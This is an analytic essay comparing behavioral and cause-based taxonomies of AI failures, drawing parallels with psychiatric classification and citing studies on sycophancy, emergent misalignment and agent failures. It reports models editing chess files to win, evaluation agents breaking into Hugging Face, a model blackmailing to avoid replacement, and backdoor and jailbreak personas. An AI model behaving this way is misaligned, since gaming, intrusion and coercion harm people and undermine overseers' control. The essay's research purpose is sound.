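Incident reporting depends on classifying failures by behavior, because hospitals would file very few reports if they had to find the internal fault first. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) adapts the conferences at which surgeons review cases that went wrong. In its scheme, a doctor who notices a problem with an AI tool records the tool's input and output, what a safe answer would have been and what harm could have followed. Investigators may later add the model version and system logs, but reviewers classify the event even if nobody can recover them.

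A regulator can likewise check whether a model gives dangerous medical advice before anyone knows why. *Medicine for artificial intelligence* (2025) urges regulators to require reports of known failures under standard diagnostic labels. It offers a prototype manual, DSA-1, which lists 45 AI disorders in nine chapters. The researchers drafted the manual with help from language models and without an expert panel, and they have not yet measured whether users agree on the labels. The manual groups disorders by shared symptoms or causes, so it is not purely behavioral. It also splits hallucination into several disorders by supposed source, such as faulty memory or a misread prompt.

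### Psychopathia Machinalis

*Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025), by Nell Watson and Ali Hessami, is a similar manual that has had at least a small test. It describes 32 dysfunctions on seven axes. The psychiatric names are analogies, and Watson and Hessami do not claim that a model suffers or is conscious.

| Axis | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Knowing | Synthetic Confabulation: the model confidently presents invented facts. |
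| Cognitive | Thinking | Obsessive-Computational Disorder: the model gets stuck in needless loops of reasoning. |
| Alignment | Following human intentions | Parasitic Hyperempathy: the model puts the user's comfort ahead of accuracy. |
| Ontological | Describing itself | Hallucination of Origin: the model invents a personal history. |
| Tool and interface | Acting through other software | Tool–Interface Decontextualization: the model loses important context when it passes instructions to a tool. |
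| Memetic | Resisting harmful ideas | Symbiotic Delusion Syndrome: the model and a user reinforce a shared delusion. |
| Revaluation | Keeping its values | Terminal Value Rebinding: the meaning of the model's goals gradually shifts. |

The manual classifies a failure by how it looks, whatever its technical source. If an attacker secretly trains a model to turn hostile when it sees a certain phrase, the diagnosis could be Personality Inversion. The same label would fit ChatGPT when a well-known prompt makes it play a rule-breaking character. A shared label is convenient for a user who sees only the hostile character, but an engineer would have to handle a tampered model and a clever prompt quite differently.

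Causes still enter the manual indirectly. Watson and Hessami included a dysfunction only if it had a plausible and distinct cause specific to AI. They separated Personality Inversion from a disorder in which a model imitates disturbed human behavior from its training data, partly because the two have different origins. A user with only a transcript might not be able to tell the two apart. DSM-III mostly avoided this problem by leaving causes out of its definitions.

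Watson and Hessami call the manual partly speculative, and they expect the worst revaluation failures mainly in hypothetical future systems. Including these failures may help people prepare, but some entries therefore rest on much less observation than others.

### What the pilot measured

To test whether people would apply the labels consistently, Watson and Hessami recruited 12 colleagues. A quarter called themselves novices, half adept and a quarter experts. Each read 20 short descriptions of real incidents and chose one of three suggested diagnoses for every description. On average, 83.8% of the answers to a description matched the most common one. For one pair of experts, kappa was 0.70.

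The first figure needs a baseline. With three options, it is tempting to assume that people who guessed would score 33%. But the most common answer depends on the votes themselves, so even random votes will often match it. If 12 people guess among three options, at least four of them must land on the same one, and usually five or six do. The average is 5.73 out of 12, or about 48%. Applying the same correction that kappa uses gives:

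(0.838 − 0.478) / (1 − 0.478) ≈ 0.69

So the raters did much better than chance, though 83.8% makes the margin look larger than it is. The expert figure is less reliable, because Watson and Hessami report only one of the three possible pairs of experts, and a few vignettes would have changed the result considerably. Assuming chance agreement of one in three, a kappa of 0.70 means that the pair agreed on 16 of the 20 vignettes. Agreement on 14 would have given 0.55, and agreement on 18 would have given 0.85.

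A bigger problem is that the vignettes gave away many of the answers. One describes a study that concluded a model "lies about its own reasoning", and one of the three options is a disorder defined as "Lies about its own reasoning process". Another describes a "malicious twin persona" and offers a disorder that involves an "evil twin" persona. Raters could match the words without understanding the categories. In practice, a person classifying a failure would start with a long transcript and 32 labels. In the study by Boberg and colleagues, doctors choosing from 30 diagnoses often disagreed.

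Some of the vignettes aren't about AI misbehavior. In March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT's caching system, which stores data for quick reuse, showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. In 2012 faulty trading code cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Both are ordinary software faults, and the manual's definition excludes "isolated errors or simple bugs". A third vignette describes the behavior of a person, an engineer who founded a church to worship AI. The raters could not answer "none of these".

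All 12 raters could have agreed that the caching fault was Cross-Session Context Shunting, the manual's term for leaking data between users. That label would describe the leak accurately, but it would put a mistake in a company's web service under the same heading as a model that had learned to confuse one conversation with another. The pilot supports the manual's reliability under easy conditions but provides almost no evidence of its validity.

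### Engineers' lists of failed tasks

Engineers have made plainer lists of failures for AI agents, which are models that use tools such as web browsers to carry out tasks in many steps. Agents leave detailed logs, so an annotator can look for the step where a task went wrong.

One widely used list, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), covers systems in which several agents work together. Cemri and colleagues published it in 2025, with 14 failure modes in three groups. *Repair or Resample* (2026) condensed these into four categories. Three annotators trained on practice examples and then labeled logs independently. Their kappa for the main category, calculated with a version for more than two raters, was 0.62. That is a little lower than the expert figure for *Psychopathia Machinalis*, but these annotators worked from full logs instead of short summaries.

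A list of failure types made from one kind of system may not fit another. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) tested MAST on failures that developers had reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site. In a random sample of 50, its authors judged that 39 did not fit any MAST category. An indirect method, which matched their own 65 failure types to MAST's 14, gave 33. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50 cases, a kappa of only about 0.32, so the exact share is uncertain, but by either count most of the failures fell outside MAST's list. MAST did make finer distinctions about how agents coordinate, which is what it was designed for.

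Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, found that MAST fit much better on its own collection of logs. When they ran their diagnostic tool on the 1,022 logs in that collection, only 7.6% received a label with no MAST counterpart. The two tests compared MAST with different lists, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that anyone who adopts a behavioral list should first try it on failures from their own systems.

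Barke and colleagues' AgentRx framework has nine categories of failure, including ignoring instructions, inventing information, misreading a tool's output and losing contact with an outside system. For each of 170 failed runs, annotators identified the critical failure, meaning the first error from which the agent never recovered, and gave it one label. Three people independently labeled 30 of the runs, and the average kappa between pairs was 0.89, which is excellent. Agreement was probably this high because the categories are concrete and each comes with yes-or-no questions. But all 30 runs came from the three kinds of task used to develop the categories, so agreement might be lower on other kinds of task.

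Annotators took more than 20 minutes on average to label a run, so Barke and colleagues also automated the labeling with a language model. With the best settings for each kind of task, the automated version chose the right category in 46% to 66% of runs. In online shopping tasks, the most common failure was that the user had not given the agent enough information, and the automated version never labeled this failure correctly.

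Barke and colleagues call their categories "root causes", but annotators assign them from the logs. In one example, an agent checks a shop's catalog and reports 11 available T-shirt options, but a recount of the same data gives a different number. The label "misreading a tool's output" identifies the step an engineer needs to fix, but it doesn't explain why the model miscounted, which might depend on its training, the format of the data or the length of the log.

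Even locating the first error can be difficult. In another run, an agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned its next steps accordingly. A safety filter blocked it at step 51, and the automated version attributed the failure to the filter. A person who looked only at the end of the run would have made the same mistake.

### The case for sorting by mechanism

Classifying AI failures by behavior can separate failures that share a cause. Jeong tries to avoid this in M-CARE, which sorts 20 cases by where he thinks the cause lies. He distinguishes the trained network (the "core") from the instructions and surroundings in which it operates (the "shell").

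| Category | Cases | Where Jeong places the cause |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF performance artifacts | 7 | Post-training that rewards answers for seeming good |
| Shell-core override | 4 | Instructions that override the model's usual behavior |
| Context and memory | 2 | The model's relation to what it has stored or read so far |
| Core identity and plasticity | 3 | The network's own tendencies, and how easily instructions change them |
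| Stress, methodology and boundary conditions | 5 | No single place |

The numbers add up to 21 because one case appears in two categories. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is post-training that rewards the answers people prefer.

The first category is the best argument for the approach. Its cases include an agent that never asks what an unclear request means, one that finishes tasks it should have dropped, and models that agree with a wrong medical diagnosis. Jeong thinks these problems all arise because human raters tend to mark a model down for asking, stopping, disagreeing or admitting doubt. A manual that classified failures by behavior would give an engineer who finds one of these problems no reason to look for the others. If Jeong is right, the engineer should look for them, and a single change in training might reduce them all.

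The approach can also separate failures that look alike, such as hallucinations that come from errors in the training data and those that come from a model's instructions.

The last category in the table is a weakness because it holds a quarter of the cases but no shared mechanism defines it. It collects edge cases and lessons about method, such as a model that looks healthy or sick depending on how researchers measure its behavior.

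### Measured causes and inferred causes

Jeong grades the evidence for every case, which makes M-CARE easier to check than most alternatives. Eight cases rest on anecdotes or self-reports, eleven on structured observation with partial controls, and one on a controlled experiment. No outside group has replicated any of them.

All eight of the weakest cases come from one AI agent, Hazel_OC, which posted reports about itself on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Hazel_OC supplied five of the seven cases in the RLHF category. In one, it reported that 76 of the 312 instructions it received over 30 days were ambiguous, and that it asked no questions about them and interpreted 54% of them correctly.

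The agent also supplied the explanation, suggesting that its training had penalized signs of uncertainty, that guessing felt quicker than asking, and that its stored memories made it think it already knew enough. Only the first is a fault of RLHF, and nobody ran the obvious test of comparing the same model before and after RLHF. Once its instructions required the agent to ask questions, the serious misunderstandings stopped for the ten days of the trial. That result is equally consistent with a cause in training and with earlier instructions that never told the agent to ask.

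Jeong admits that several of these conditions may be aspects of one agent's behavior rather than separate disorders. Researchers would need to check whether they occur separately in other agents.

The controlled experiment is much more convincing. Two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, played many rounds of a game in which a player could gain by betraying the other, but both did better if both cooperated. Without special instructions, they cooperated in about 95% of rounds. Jeong then told one copy to "Win first, be aggressive, be decisive" and the other to play carefully and never lose. Cooperation fell to about 20%, although neither instruction mentioned betrayal. Only the instructions had changed, so they must have caused the drop.

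Jeong measured this cause without looking inside the network. The experiment doesn't explain how a few words changed the model's choices, but a developer who wants to restore cooperation knows which words to delete.

Jeong's attempt to generalize the finding is weaker. He scored the influence of instructions in five games, from 0.75 in this one down to 0.10 in chess, and he advises readers to treat the scores only as a ranking. In three of the games, the raw changes were almost identical, at 0.22 in Avalon (a game of hidden roles), 0.22 in Codenames (a word game) and 0.24 in chess. Jeong then rescaled them to 0.58, 0.35 and 0.10, so the order of these three games depends on his rescaling method.

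M-CARE is part of a larger program that Jeong (2026) compares to the growth of clinical medicine in *Model Medicine*. He proposes five layers of diagnosis, from scans of the network to changes over time. The scanning tool exists and the second layer is partly developed, but he says the other three are conceptual and the framework for treatment is "entirely theoretical". M-CARE therefore assigns causes before most of the instruments for finding them exist. The first two editions of the DSM also drew their causes mostly from theory, but unlike M-CARE, they did not grade their own evidence.

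### Two ways to pursue the wrong goal

The older distinction in AI safety between specification gaming and goal misgeneralization shows that people can sometimes identify a cause without scanning a network or guessing.

In specification gaming, a system does well on the goal its designers wrote down but not on the one they meant. In a standard example that OpenAI described in 2016, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle three buoys forever, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the course.

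In goal misgeneralization, the written goal is correct, but the system learns a different one that happened to match it during training. Suppose a program earns a point for reaching a coin, and in every training level the coin lies at the far right. The program may learn to run to the right, and will then run past the coin if a designer moves it.

In both cases an observer sees a program skillfully doing something useless, but checking the score tells them apart. The boat was earning plenty of points, so the fault lay in the scoring, which designers would change. The program that runs past the coin earns nothing, so the fault lies in what it learned, and designers would respond by varying the coin's position. This check requires access to the scoring rule but not to the network's computations. It is harder to do for a language model, whose training may combine many kinds of reward.

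Behavioral labels can miss this completely. The pilot for *Psychopathia Machinalis* included the boat race as a vignette, with three options for classifying it: a disorder of excessive niceness, one in which a model invents new goals, and one in which it pursues the opposite of its goals. None fits, because the boat was pursuing exactly the goal it had been given.

M-CARE includes specification gaming. Its example is two language models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, which were told to win at chess and changed the game's files instead of finding better moves. Jeong explains that the instructions specified the result but did not limit how the models could achieve it. This identifies the loophole the models used, but we can't tell from the chess games whether their training had rewarded similar shortcuts.

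The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, has a more cautious way to record causes. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022), by Pittaras and McGregor, gives each incident three kinds of label: what the system was meant to do (such as translation or face recognition), the method it used (such as a particular kind of neural network), and technical reasons why it may have failed.

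The scheme labels these reasons "potential causal factors". That wording suits a database built from public reports, since outsiders can rarely confirm what went wrong inside a company's system. A safety engineer can still search for past failures of systems with the same purpose or method and see which causes others suspected. But the engineer needs to know whether each entry relies on a company's investigation or an informed guess.

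### One incident, classified both ways

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

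OpenAI reported that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. The nearest label in *Psychopathia Machinalis* is Parasitic Hyperempathy, which covers a model that puts a user's emotional comfort ahead of the facts. This describes the flattery well but is a weaker fit for fueling anger. If the model had also encouraged a user's false beliefs, Symbiotic Delusion Syndrome might apply too, and one faulty update would have two diagnoses. AgentRx has no obvious category for the incident, because a flattering answer doesn't necessarily make a task fail.

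The behavioral label would have been useful before the release. None of the checks OpenAI used to decide whether to launch tested for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI released it anyway. A standard list of failures that included sycophancy might have prompted someone to test for it, whatever the cause. But an engineer could not have learned from the label that the problem arrived with one update, or where in that update to look.

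M-CARE classifies the incident as an RLHF performance artifact, and Jeong describes it as a treatment that made the disease worse. This classification gives engineers a reason to examine the rewards used in training and links the incident to other failures that may have the same cause. It also makes the cause sound more certain than OpenAI did.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, it gave a longer and more tentative account. The update had combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' stored memories also seemed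 to worsen the problem in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that this happened generally.

In a summary table, Jeong attributes the failure to successive rounds of RLHF that amplified sycophancy. OpenAI attributes it to one update in which several changes may have interacted. Both explanations could be true, but testing them would require different experiments. To test OpenAI's, engineers could retrain the model without the thumbs-up reward, then without each of the other changes, and compare the results. OpenAI did not report such a comparison.

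The incident looks more like specification gaming than goal misgeneralization. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a flattering model scores well on a measure OpenAI chose. The favorable response in the user trial supports this, though it doesn't prove that the thumbs-up reward caused the flattery.

### A joint record

A record with separate fields could preserve information about both behavior and mechanism. Mui and colleagues' scheme for hospitals comes close to this. Reviewers record what triggered a failure, its mechanism, its effect on care and the corrective action. In one example, an AI tool recommends an antibiotic to a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin, and the combination raises the risk of bleeding. The corrective actions include an automatic check for drug interactions and a pharmacist's review.

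The entry for mechanism, however, is that the tool failed to recognize the interaction, which mostly restates the behavior. The tool may never have learned about the interaction, or it may have learned about it but failed to use the information about warfarin. Two clinicians agreed on all 20 classifications in five such cases, but their initials match those of two of the framework's authors. Even independent agreement would not show that a mechanism was correct.

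Adding a field for evidence about the cause would expose this problem. The table shows records with this field for the GPT-4o update and two of the M-CARE cases.

| Field | GPT-4o update | Agent that never asked questions | Haiku in the cooperation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Flattered users, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive acts | Asked nothing about 76 ambiguous instructions | Cooperation fell from about 95% to about 20% |
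| Suspected cause | Several training changes that together weakened the main reward signal | Post-training that penalized signs of uncertainty | Competitive instructions |
| Evidence for the cause | Strong for the update as a whole, because the problem arrived with it. Weak for any one change, because OpenAI published no test that separated them. | Weak: the agent's own explanation | Strong: an experiment that changed only the instructions |
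| Remedy and result | A new system prompt reduced much of the harm, and OpenAI then restored the previous version. | An instruction to ask questions, with no costly misunderstandings in ten days | Remove the instructions; cooperation was about 95% without them |

The evidence field shows that only the last case supports a firm diagnosis by mechanism, though the three suspected causes would otherwise look equally well established. The field should also specify exactly which claim the evidence supports. As the GPT-4o column shows, OpenAI could be confident that the update caused the problem without knowing which part of it was responsible.

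The behavior field should use a plain description instead of a diagnostic name where possible. Another researcher can check the description "Asked nothing about 76 ambiguous instructions", but Jeong's name for the same case, "Clarification Aversion Syndrome", suggests a motive. A standard label beside the description could help people search for similar cases.

The person filing the report could fill in the behavior field on the first day and leave the suspected cause blank. Others could add or correct the cause later without changing the original observation, as OpenAI would have needed to do when it revised its explanation within a week. If companies and incident databases kept enough of these records, researchers could select the cases with well-supported causes and count how often the same behavior had the same cause.

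## Whether causes follow the behavioral categories

If every behavioral category had a single cause of its own, classifying by behavior and classifying by mechanism would produce the same groups. The groups differ when one label covers several causes, as "intermittent fever" could cover malaria and relapsing fever, or when one cause produces conditions with different labels, as syphilis does. Researchers have found signs of both patterns in psychiatric patients and in AI models. It is harder to tell whether the new groups they propose match the causes more closely.

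### General paresis

General paresis is the clearest case of psychiatry finding a disorder's cause. In 1822 the French physician Antoine Bayle described asylum patients who developed delusions of grandeur, then dementia and paralysis. At autopsy, the membranes around their brains were inflamed. Doctors argued for decades about whether the cause was heredity, drink or syphilis. A blood test for syphilis, introduced in 1906, was positive in most patients with paresis. In 1913 Hideyo Noguchi and J. W. Moore reported finding the syphilis bacterium in the brains of 14 of 70 people who died of paresis.

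The discovery showed that symptoms had misled doctors in two ways. Some patients with paresis seemed manic and others depressed or demented, so one infection had been producing several syndromes. Many people with delusions of grandeur also did not have syphilis.

But the symptom approach deserves some credit. Bayle's description picked out a group of patients similar enough for later researchers to look for a common cause, which is what Robins and Guze hoped good descriptions would do. Paresis was an unusually easy case, because every patient had the same infection. Even so, most people with untreated syphilis never developed paresis, so other factors must have influenced who did.

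### One cause behind several diagnoses

For most mental disorders, researchers have found many small genetic influences instead of one large cause. In *Mapping the genetic landscape across 14 psychiatric disorders*, Grotzinger, Werme and colleagues (2025) used data on 1,056,201 cases to measure how much the disorders share these influences. For each pair of disorders, they estimated a genetic correlation, which is 1 if the same variants affect the risk of both in the same way and 0 if the influences are unrelated. They then looked for factors that could explain the correlations, much as HiTOP's developers do with symptoms.

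They found five factors. The Mental Elf's *Shared genetic patterns found across 14 psychiatric disorders* lists the disorders under each:

| Factor | Disorders |
|---|---|
| Compulsive | Anorexia nervosa, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), Tourette's syndrome, anxiety disorders |
| Schizophrenia and bipolar | Schizophrenia, bipolar disorder |
| Neurodevelopmental | Autism, ADHD, Tourette's syndrome |
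| Internalizing | Major depression, PTSD, anxiety disorders |
| Substance use | Alcohol, opioid and cannabis use disorders, nicotine dependence, ADHD |

On average, the factors explained about 66% of the genetic variance in each disorder. Grotzinger and colleagues linked the factors to 238 places in the genome. They found very few places that affected only schizophrenia or only bipolar disorder, and very few that affected only one of depression, PTSD and anxiety. The factors may also differ in their biology, since the genes behind the schizophrenia and bipolar factor tended to be active in excitatory neurons, which stimulate other neurons, while the internalizing factor was associated with the cells that insulate nerve fibers.

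This overlap complicates Ghaemi and Ruffalo's genetic argument that schizophrenia and bipolar disorder are separate categories, although overlap alone does not refute it. The genetic results don't support merging all mental disorders either. *Isolating transdiagnostic effects reveals specific genetic profiles in psychiatric disorders* examined 11 disorders and found an average genetic correlation of only 0.29. The correlation was 0.90 between anxiety and depression but −0.11 between OCD and ADHD. A model with one general factor fit these data rather poorly, scoring 0.82 on a measure for which researchers usually want at least 0.90.

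*Immune markers mediate genetic relationships between immune diseases and psychiatric disorders* (Breunig, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applied the five-factor model to 13 disorders, with newer data for three of them, and the model scored 0.97 on that measure. But Grotzinger was also the senior author of that study, and much of the data was the same, so it is closer to an update than an independent replication.

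A shared genetic factor is also only a small part of what causes a disorder. Breunig and colleagues estimate that common genetic variants explain 7% of the differences between people in their liability to depression, and 22% for schizophrenia. If the shared factors explain 66% of each contribution, they account for about 5% of the differences for depression and 15% for schizophrenia. The rest comes from rarer variants, life experience and other causes.

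Some of the genetic overlap could come from misdiagnosis. Suppose depression and anxiety had completely different genetic causes, but doctors often gave one diagnosis to patients who had the other. Each group in the study would then contain people with either disorder, and the two disorders would appear to share genes. Misdiagnosis is a real possibility, because the DSM-5 field trials found poor agreement between clinicians on both diagnoses. It probably doesn't explain all of the overlap, because doctors rarely confuse anorexia with Tourette's syndrome, and those two also share a genetic factor. A genetic correlation can also arise if one disorder leads to another, for example if ADHD makes people more likely to start smoking.

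The main analyses used only people of European ancestry, because the African and East Asian samples were much smaller. The researchers also started with people who already had diagnoses and looked for what the diagnoses had in common, so they could find one cause behind several diagnoses but not several causes behind one. More data of the same kind would not remove this limit, because finding several causes behind one diagnosis requires researchers to divide patients who share it into groups.

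### Three kinds of psychosis?

The Bipolar-Schizophrenia Network for Intermediate Phenotypes (B-SNIP), a group of American research centers, has made the most sustained attempt to do so. It recruited people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder with psychosis, or schizoaffective disorder, which combines features of the other two. *Psychosis Biotypes* (Clementz, Parker and colleagues, 2021) reports results from two samples, of 711 and 717 patients.

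The patients took tests of memory and reasoning. They also did tasks in which they had to stop themselves from pressing a button or looking at a light, and they listened to sounds while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The researchers condensed 44 measurements into nine scores. They then used a clustering procedure, which puts people with similar scores together, without telling it anyone's diagnosis or symptoms. Each sample divided into three groups:

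- Biotype 1 had poor scores on the thinking tests and weak brain responses to sounds.
- Biotype 2 also had poor scores on the thinking tests, but with too much background brain activity and the most trouble holding back a response.
- Biotype 3 was close to normal on nearly everything.

Patients with each of the three diagnoses appeared in every biotype. When the researchers sorted the second sample using the rule from the first, 89% of patients were assigned to the same biotype, and 88.5% were when the researchers applied the second sample's rule to the first. If the groups are real, the first two biotypes are good candidates for similar problems with different causes. A doctor who saw only the poor cognitive scores could not tell whether a patient's brain responds too weakly or has too much background activity.

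But this kind of replication does not show that psychosis comes in three natural groups. If we divided a thousand adults into thirds by height, the average heights of the tallest and shortest thirds would differ by about 2.2 standard deviations, and the same cutoffs would work well on another thousand adults, even though height has no natural groups. The biotypes differ from each other by 2.1 to 2.6 standard deviations on combinations of the scores that the researchers used to create them, so we should expect large differences even if psychosis has no natural groups.

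B-SNIP researchers Parker, Trotti and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Differentiating Biomarker Features and Familial Characteristics of B-SNIP Psychosis Biotypes* that clustering produces groups whether or not any exist. They repeated the analysis with 1,907 patients and used 24 statistical methods to estimate the number of groups. Three was the most common estimate, but only 10 methods produced it. They needed more than 1,000 patients to assign people to biotypes consistently. They don't regard the biotypes as final, because the result depends on the measurements and methods they chose.

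Evidence from outside the original scores is more informative. Clementz and colleagues found that resting brain activity differed clearly between biotypes but not between diagnoses. This is encouraging, but they recorded it in the pauses between sounds during one of the tests they had used to form the biotypes, so it was not very independent of the original scores. Parker and colleagues also tested patients' close relatives who did not have psychosis. Relatives of people in Biotype 1, for example, had weaker brain responses than other relatives, which medication can't easily explain.

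Brain scans offer a stricter test because the researchers had not used them to form the biotypes. *Supervised machine learning classification of psychosis biotypes based on brain structure* compared 557 patients with 251 healthy people. A computer model tried to distinguish each group of patients from the healthy people using only the density of gray matter:

| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biotype 1 | 0.70 |
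| Biotype 2 | 0.65 |
| Biotype 3 | 0.56 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.64 |
| Schizoaffective disorder | 0.64 |
| Bipolar disorder with psychosis | 0.59 |

The averages are nearly equal, at about 0.64 for the biotypes and 0.62 for the diagnoses. Only the model for Biotype 1 did not also tend to pick out patients from other groups, so Biotype 1 is the best candidate for a distinct condition. Biotype 3 may simply contain everyone whose illness these tests don't detect.

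Even a distinct biotype could have several causes. *The Brain Architecture of Schizophrenia-Bipolar Psychosis Spectrum*, from Psychiatry at the Margins, compares the first two biotypes to a group of people with both poor kidney function and insulin resistance. Many have kidney disease caused by diabetes, but others have kidney disease from another cause and happen to be insulin resistant. Such a group is worth studying, but doctors would be wrong to assume that everyone in it has the same disease.

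### When a model agrees too readily

AI researchers can test for separate causes more directly than psychiatrists can, because they can change the activity inside a model and observe the effect on its behavior. For example, they could test whether flattering users and agreeing with their mistakes, which are both called sycophancy, have separate causes.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, studied three behaviors. In sycophantic agreement, a model accepts a user's false claim although it gives the right answer when asked neutrally. In genuine agreement, it accepts a true claim. In sycophantic praise, it flatters the user, whether or not the claim is true. If a user says that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees and says "You are brilliant", it shows both sycophantic behaviors.

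The researchers wrote simple questions about arithmetic and facts, and recorded the activity inside several models as they processed answers with and without each behavior. Activity at any point in a network is a long list of numbers. For each behavior, the researchers calculated a "direction":

direction = average activity with the behavior − average activity without it

A language model processes text in a series of layers. In the early layers of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07, although it rose somewhat in the last layers. The direction for praise was largely unrelated to both throughout.

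A direction might only reflect a behavior without helping to cause it. To check, the researchers added each direction to the model's activity while it was answering, a technique called steering:

new activity = old activity + strength × direction

If all three behaviors had one cause, steering any one of them should change the other two. The table shows the average changes, in percentage points, for two of the models. Llama-3.1-8B is a smaller model from Meta.

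| Model and behavior steered | Change in that behavior | Largest change in another behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

This is strong evidence that flattery and agreement with false claims work differently, but weaker evidence that agreement with true claims and agreement with false claims do. The experiment used only questions the model could answer correctly, so before steering, the model accepted nearly all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. If a single mechanism controlled both kinds of agreement, strengthening it would make the model accept more false claims, but the model could hardly accept more true ones. Weakening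 it would make the model reject true claims, but the model could hardly accept fewer false ones. A single mechanism could therefore produce the same results as two separate ones.

A harder set of questions, about popular misconceptions such as what lies beneath Denver's airport, partly avoids this problem. Before steering, Qwen3-30B went along with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its answers, so the rate could easily rise or fall. Steering sycophantic agreement changed that behavior 4.5 times as much as it changed any other, and steering genuine agreement changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much as it changed any other. The two behaviors separate less cleanly than they did on the simple questions, but the result would be hard to explain if a single mechanism controlled both.

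In longer conversations, where users kept pressing a false belief, steering sycophantic agreement made the model give in about a quarter of a turn earlier. Steering genuine agreement had almost no effect on when it gave in. But the two had similar effects on the number of times the model changed its position, raising it by 0.14 and 0.10.

Researchers may be able to divide sycophancy further. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) notes that earlier work had not tried to separate subtypes of sycophantic agreement, such as giving in on a fact and adopting the user's opinion. But all these distinctions began with behavior. A reader of the conversation can tell praise from agreement, so a more precise behavioral label would have separated them without access to the network.

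### Different routes to a false answer

False answers are harder to separate by reading them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, produced some of its answers. They found that its default response to a question about a person was to say it didn't know. When a name was familiar, other internal features suppressed this default and let the model answer, but for a made-up person the default stayed in place. When the researchers switched on the features for familiar names, the model invented facts about the made-up person.

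The same thing can happen without interference. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper he had not written. They think the model recognized the name strongly enough to suppress "I don't know" but had not learned which papers were his.

Other false answers had a different cause. When the researchers gave the model a difficult calculation and suggested an answer, it worked backward to produce intermediate steps that led to that answer. A user would see a confident falsehood in both cases. A test of whether the model knows its limits might catch the error about Karpathy, but to catch the false calculation, a tester would need to change the suggested answer and see whether the steps changed too.

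These are detailed studies of individual answers, so they show that false answers can have different causes but not how common each cause is. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Investigators may know exactly what AI agents did and still have to work out why. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. "Unauthorized intrusion" would be an accurate label in either case, but the two motives could lead to different behavior if the agents already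 knew the scoring rules.

### One internal cause, several kinds of misbehavior

Emergent misalignment is the best-known evidence that a single cause can produce many kinds of AI failure. It occurs when developers train a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, and the model then misbehaves in unrelated situations. Someone who recorded only behavior might classify dangerous medical advice, encouragement of crime and hostility to humans as three separate problems.

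Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for a shared cause in OpenAI's models. They trained copies of GPT-4o, each on incorrect advice about a single subject, such as health or car maintenance. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many simpler patterns called features, to see what the training had changed. One feature was especially active in the misaligned copies. In ordinary text, it responded most to quotations from morally bad characters, so they called it a "toxic persona" feature.

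Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made it misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned copies reduced their misbehavior. The feature therefore helps cause a wide range of failures. The researchers also found other features that affected misalignment, including some connected with sarcasm. Two models may therefore give the same terrible advice for different reasons, one as though telling a dark joke and the other in imitation of a villain.

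Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions and recorded the internal activity typical of each emotion. These patterns influence what the model does, but Anthropic does not claim that the model feels anything. The researchers examined the "desperate" pattern in two very different kinds of misbehavior.

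In the first test, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It read emails showing that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge of replacing it was having an affair. An early version of the model used blackmail in 22% of such scenarios, although the released version rarely does. The "desperate" pattern became more active as the model reasoned about how little time it had left and chose blackmail. Steering with this pattern raised the rate of blackmail, while steering with the "calm" pattern lowered it.

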